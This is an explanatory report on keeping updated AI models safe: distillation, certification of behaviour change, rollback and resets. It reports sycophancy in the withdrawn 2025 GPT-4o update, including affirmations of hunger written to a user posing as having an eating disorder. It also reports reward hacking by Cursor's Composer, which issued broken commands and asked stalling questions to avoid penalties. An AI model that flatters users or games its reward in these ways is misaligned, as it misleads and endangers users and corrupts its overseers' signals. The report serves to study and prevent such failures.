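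On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when it could see an example. The model with the example served as the teacher for self-distillation. It diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the examples. With self-distillation, a 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. It performed worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt.

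On-policy self-distillation can also damage a model's reasoning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) describes training five models that reason at length before answering, using a teacher that was given full solutions to mathematics problems. All five became less accurate on competition problems, and the accuracy of the worst affected fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to hesitate or backtrack, and the trained models used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". The damage appeared mainly when the models had room for long answers, so a test that allows only short answers could miss it.

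*Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that protects old tasks more directly. The method keeps a small set of old prompts but not their answers. Before each new task, it freezes a copy of the current model and has the copy answer the old prompts again. It then trains the new version to match the frozen copy's word probabilities throughout those answers. Unlike Usama and Qadir's anchoring, this covers whole answers, not just the choice of a letter.

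On a sequence of eight varied tasks, Li and colleagues' method reached an average final score of 64.5, compared with 62.7 for the best alternative and 59.7 with no protection. Its results on school mathematics were less consistent. After two later tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model still solved 74% of the problems with the method and 8% without it, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 24% with the method and 30% without it. The smaller model still used the required answer format 89% of the time, so checking only the format would not have revealed the loss.

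For ordinary language models, Li and colleagues show that the KL divergence between whole answers equals the sum of the expected divergences at each word. This equality would bound the change in behaviour on a prompt if training sampled enough of the frozen copy's answers. Their experiments used one answer per prompt and 64 prompts per old task, so the equality does not certify the trained model. The frozen copy is only the latest version of the model, so the method cannot restore anything that version has already forgotten.

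### Where certification stops

The certificates for answer letters mostly carried over to written answers to the same questions, but not to open conversation. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and had another model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Re-batching alone, with no change to the models, altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. Re-batching can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change one word and, through it, every later word.

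Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of responses. Anchored updates changed 28–36% on Llama and 23–25% on Qwen, where a tiny random change to the weights altered about as many. No update could be certified, even with a 10% tolerance. Software that gives identical results for every batch would remove part of the problem, though a tiny change to the weights would still alter many responses. The judging model may also have made mistakes, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

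A low average rate of change can also hide a high rate in one group of questions. In a test of editing, one anchored update taught the Qwen model 400 false facts. It changed only 5.3% of decisions outside the declared region, but 89% of those about closely related facts. A developer who needs to protect a particular group of questions must certify that group separately.

### Unchanged behaviour can still be bad

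If the incumbent gives a dangerous answer about a drug and the candidate corrects it, the correction counts as leakage unless the developer declared that subject. Anchoring would then train the candidate to repeat the mistake. The Qwen medical update's small gain on other subjects was also an undeclared benefit. Anchoring tends to remove such benefits along with the harm.

The certificate also places no requirement on the changes inside the region, which could all be for the worse. An operator therefore needs a second test that checks the model's responses there against correct answers. Three of the anchored updates that Usama and Qadir certified on the set-aside queries had medical gains too small to distinguish from zero.

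## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the use of rollback

Tests before release can miss harms, so operators also keep earlier versions of a system and restore one if an update turns out badly. Engineers call this *rollback*. In April 2025, OpenAI used it to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### The update that flattered its users

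The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

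A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer earns more reward as long as feedback has less than half the total weight. If feedback starts at 30% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

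The automated tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it. It gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' unease, and released the update.

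The user trial was a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well in the trial.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. To reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) late that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

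OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would block a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates. These commitments set no numerical thresholds, so they leave much to the judgment of the people who approve each release.

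### Faults outside the model

A later case shows that saving the model's weights is not enough for rollback. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused the drop and that the model's weights were unaffected, so restoring an earlier model would not have fixed the problem.

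| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waiting times | 4 March | 7 April |
| Caching change with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between uses of tools | 16 April | 20 April |

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks with the lower effort setting. LeadDev reports that the word limit measurably reduced coding quality. Anthropic attributes that drop to the limit combined with other prompt changes, so testing the limit alone might have missed it.

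Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Each change affected a different share of traffic at a different time, and neither the company's tests nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The first change stayed in place for 34 days.

### How rollback works

A full rollback system has five parts:

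1. **Saved versions.** The operator stores everything that determines behaviour, including prompts, settings and code as well as weights. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, include versioned logs and "rollback hooks" among the core components of an AI agent.
2. **Shadow release.** The candidate receives copies of live requests, but users see only the incumbent's answers.
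3. **Staged release.** A small share of users gets the candidate first, and the operator raises the share in steps.
4. **Trigger metrics.** The operator decides in advance which measurements, such as error rates or complaints, will stop the release.
5. **Restoration.** The operator sends traffic back to the saved version. OpenAI took a day over this to keep its service stable.

A Simplex fallback takes over before the system leaves its recoverable set. Rollback usually starts after some users have already met the problem.

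### How much harm occurs before detection

Suppose a product handles 400 million requests a day, about as many as Cursor Tab, and an update causes one harmful response per 100,000 requests. Users report one in 100 of these responses. The operator investigates after 20 reports, then needs two days to confirm the problem and restore the old version.

| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% of traffic |
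|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per day | 4,000 | 40 |
| Time until 20 reports | Half a day | 50 days |
| Harmful responses by then | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful responses in the next two days | 8,000 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,080 |

In this case, staging reduces the harm done while the operator responds, but not the harm done before detection, because the operator needs the same number of reports either way. Staging also requires patience, because after a week at 1% the operator would have about three reports and would probably release the update to everyone.

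A shadow release, which runs the new model on copies of real requests without showing users its responses, could find the problem sooner. A sample of 300,000 requests, about a minute's traffic, has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response. Someone still has to recognise it, and a checker that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about 300 false alarms in a sample with about three harmful responses. A shadow release also can't show how people react to the responses, so it is a weak test for flattery.

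### Releasing a new version every few hours

Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates some of its models from live use many times a week. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company releases versions so often because its training method needs data from the version it is about to improve. Users are therefore exposed to the result of each training step before the next one can begin.

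In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. Making a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The Tab update from the start of this report made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions.

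Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs tests for significant regressions before release. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

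Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Monitoring revealed a sharp fall in the number of edits. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Rollback alone would not have been enough, because the restored model would have learned the same tricks from the same reward.

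Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when the work isn't done. Their argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a programmer soon finds out whether an edit works, but many ChatGPT users liked being flattered. It also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it didn't.

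When updates are frequent, a late rollback loses more learning. If Cursor took three days to notice a problem, as OpenAI did, up to 14 more versions could have followed the faulty one. Each would have started from the version before it, so a rollback would discard whatever they had all learned.

### Resetting on a schedule

Research on *test-time adaptation* provides controlled evidence about resets, because researchers can run the same data with and without them. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier keeps adjusting to new pictures without being given the correct labels. Tent, a common method, trains the model to be more confident in its own predictions. Over time, this may reinforce the model's mistakes until it assigns nearly every picture to a few classes.

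In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods in runs of 7.5 million images whose distortions slowly changed, for instance from one kind of blur or noise to another. Their own method, also called RDumb, restored the original weights every 1,000 training steps. The table gives average accuracy over nine runs at each level of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
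| No adaptation of any kind | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, which learns only from selected predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with regular resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

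Resets work well here because relearning is quick. ETA's accuracy on a new distortion peaked after about 200 steps, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval between resets mattered little in a separate test, where accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps.

RDumb also needs no metric to trigger a reset, so it removes any damage the weights have accumulated, even if nobody has measured it. But it doesn't guarantee that adapting is better than freezing the model. With one of nine network designs, RDumb scored 8.0% at the hard level, while the frozen model scored 9.3%.

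### What a full reset throws away

Later methods are designed to reset only when necessary. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its uncertainty or its predictions change abruptly. At the medium level, the two best versions scored 2.1 and 2.6 points higher on average than RDumb, less than the 3–5 points claimed in the paper's conclusion. Most of the gain came when the distortions changed fastest, and the better version gained only half a point when they changed slowly.

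Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, also limit how much of the network they reset. Their method, ASR, detects when predictions concentrate on fewer classes than usual. It then restores the layers nearest the output, where damage tends to begin, and restores more layers if the concentration is severe. A penalty like EWC's helps recover useful knowledge that the reset removed.

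One test repeated the same four distortions 20 times. ASR's accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last. With RDumb's full resets on the same base method, accuracy rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%, so the model gained almost nothing from having seen the distortions before. At the hard level of Press and colleagues' test, ASR scored 22.2% and RDumb 15.4%.

A system can also use a saved version without resetting to it. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, had lower error than RDumb at every reset frequency tried. However, PeTTA scored only 6.0% when Lim and colleagues ran it at the hard level.

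A simpler alternative keeps the original model as a permanent teacher. In many methods, a student model instead learns from a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) points out that this teacher gradually loses its connection to the original model. If each step keeps 99.9% of the old average, the original weights make up about 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The student's errors also enter the teacher's weights, and the student then learns those errors from the teacher.

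The experiments compared a moving teacher, which changes over time, with a fixed one. Under one training objective, their accuracies on a standard test sequence were 35.5% and 35.4%. When the sequence ran 20 times, accuracy was 22.1% with the moving teacher and 36.9% with the fixed one. A very slowly changing teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions of one test but fell well behind by 100, so a trial that is too short can favour the less stable method.

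### Choosing which version to restore

An operator with many saved versions of a model has to decide which one to restore. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (June 2026), Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros tested a way to monitor successive versions of models small enough for a laptop. They trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on central-bank statements, then school science, then arithmetic. After each stage they saved the model, tested it on all three subjects, and measured its KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of other questions.

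The results for Gemma, the least stable model, show why every version is worth keeping. Accuracy is the average over the three subjects.

| Gemma version | Accuracy | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.4% | 0 |
| After central-bank statements | 52.2% | 3.0 |
| After school science | 43.8% | 3.7 |
| After arithmetic | 32.0% | 8.0 |

The best version to restore is the one from after the first stage, rather than the original or the second most recent. The last stage even made all three models worse at arithmetic, the subject they had just trained on.

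KL divergence would have been an unreliable trigger. Gemma's first update raised the divergence by 3.0 and improved accuracy by nearly 12 points. The second raised it by another 0.7 and lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Across all 18 trained versions, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.68. But the correlation was −0.85 with the subjects in their original order and −0.29 when Paula and colleagues reversed the order. They conclude that KL divergence needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervention.

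### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback trigger can respond only to behavior that is measured. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so the company depended on people noticing it after release. They noticed quickly because the flattery was obvious. A subtler change, such as slightly worse advice to people in distress, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Rollback also cannot undo a model's effects on people who have already used it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how, while the GPT-4o update was live, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. If the user had really been ill, restoring the old model would not have undone the effect of reading them. In a simulation, a program can reverse the event itself. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a method that returns an agent to its previous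 position after a bad move, which cut its falls from a simulated cliff by more than 99.8%. A deployed product cannot do this once a user has acted on bad advice or an agent has sent an email.

A bad version's behaviour can also return after a rollback if the operator later trains on feedback collected while that version was live. To prevent this, the operator would have to identify and remove those records as well as restore the old weights.

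### From a practice to a guarantee

Rollback could offer a guarantee if an operator could bound the number of harmful responses before detection. Suppose that a monitor checks every response and recognises each harmful one with probability at least r, independently of the others. The operator starts a rollback at the first one it recognises. Then

P(more than m harmful responses go unrecognised first) ≤ (1 − r)ᵐ

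With r = 1% and m = 300, this is about 5%. The bound does not depend on traffic or on how often the update causes harm. Harmful responses during restoration add to the total. At 4,000 a day, a one-hour restoration adds about 170 and a two-day restoration adds 8,000.

The value of r is the hardest assumption to justify. An operator can estimate it by planting known examples of a harm and counting how many the monitor catches, but this gives little information about r for a harm nobody has thought of. If r is zero for some kind of harm, there is no bound. The monitor's mistakes may also be related, since a monitor that misses one flattering answer will probably miss similar ones.

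False alarms make the rule less practical. If the monitor wrongly flagged one response in a million, a product with 400 million daily requests would have 400 false alarms a day, and every update would be rolled back. The operator would instead have to test whether the update triggers more alarms than the current version. That test requires more evidence, so more harmful responses would occur before a rollback.

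The saved version must also still be acceptable when the operator restores it, so someone has to keep testing it under current conditions. The bound covers one update at a time, so an operator would also need a limit on how many harmful updates get through, such as the error budget of a statistical gate. Even then, the bound counts harmful responses regardless of how serious they are. If a single response could do unacceptable damage, the operator has to prevent that response, because a rollback would come too late.
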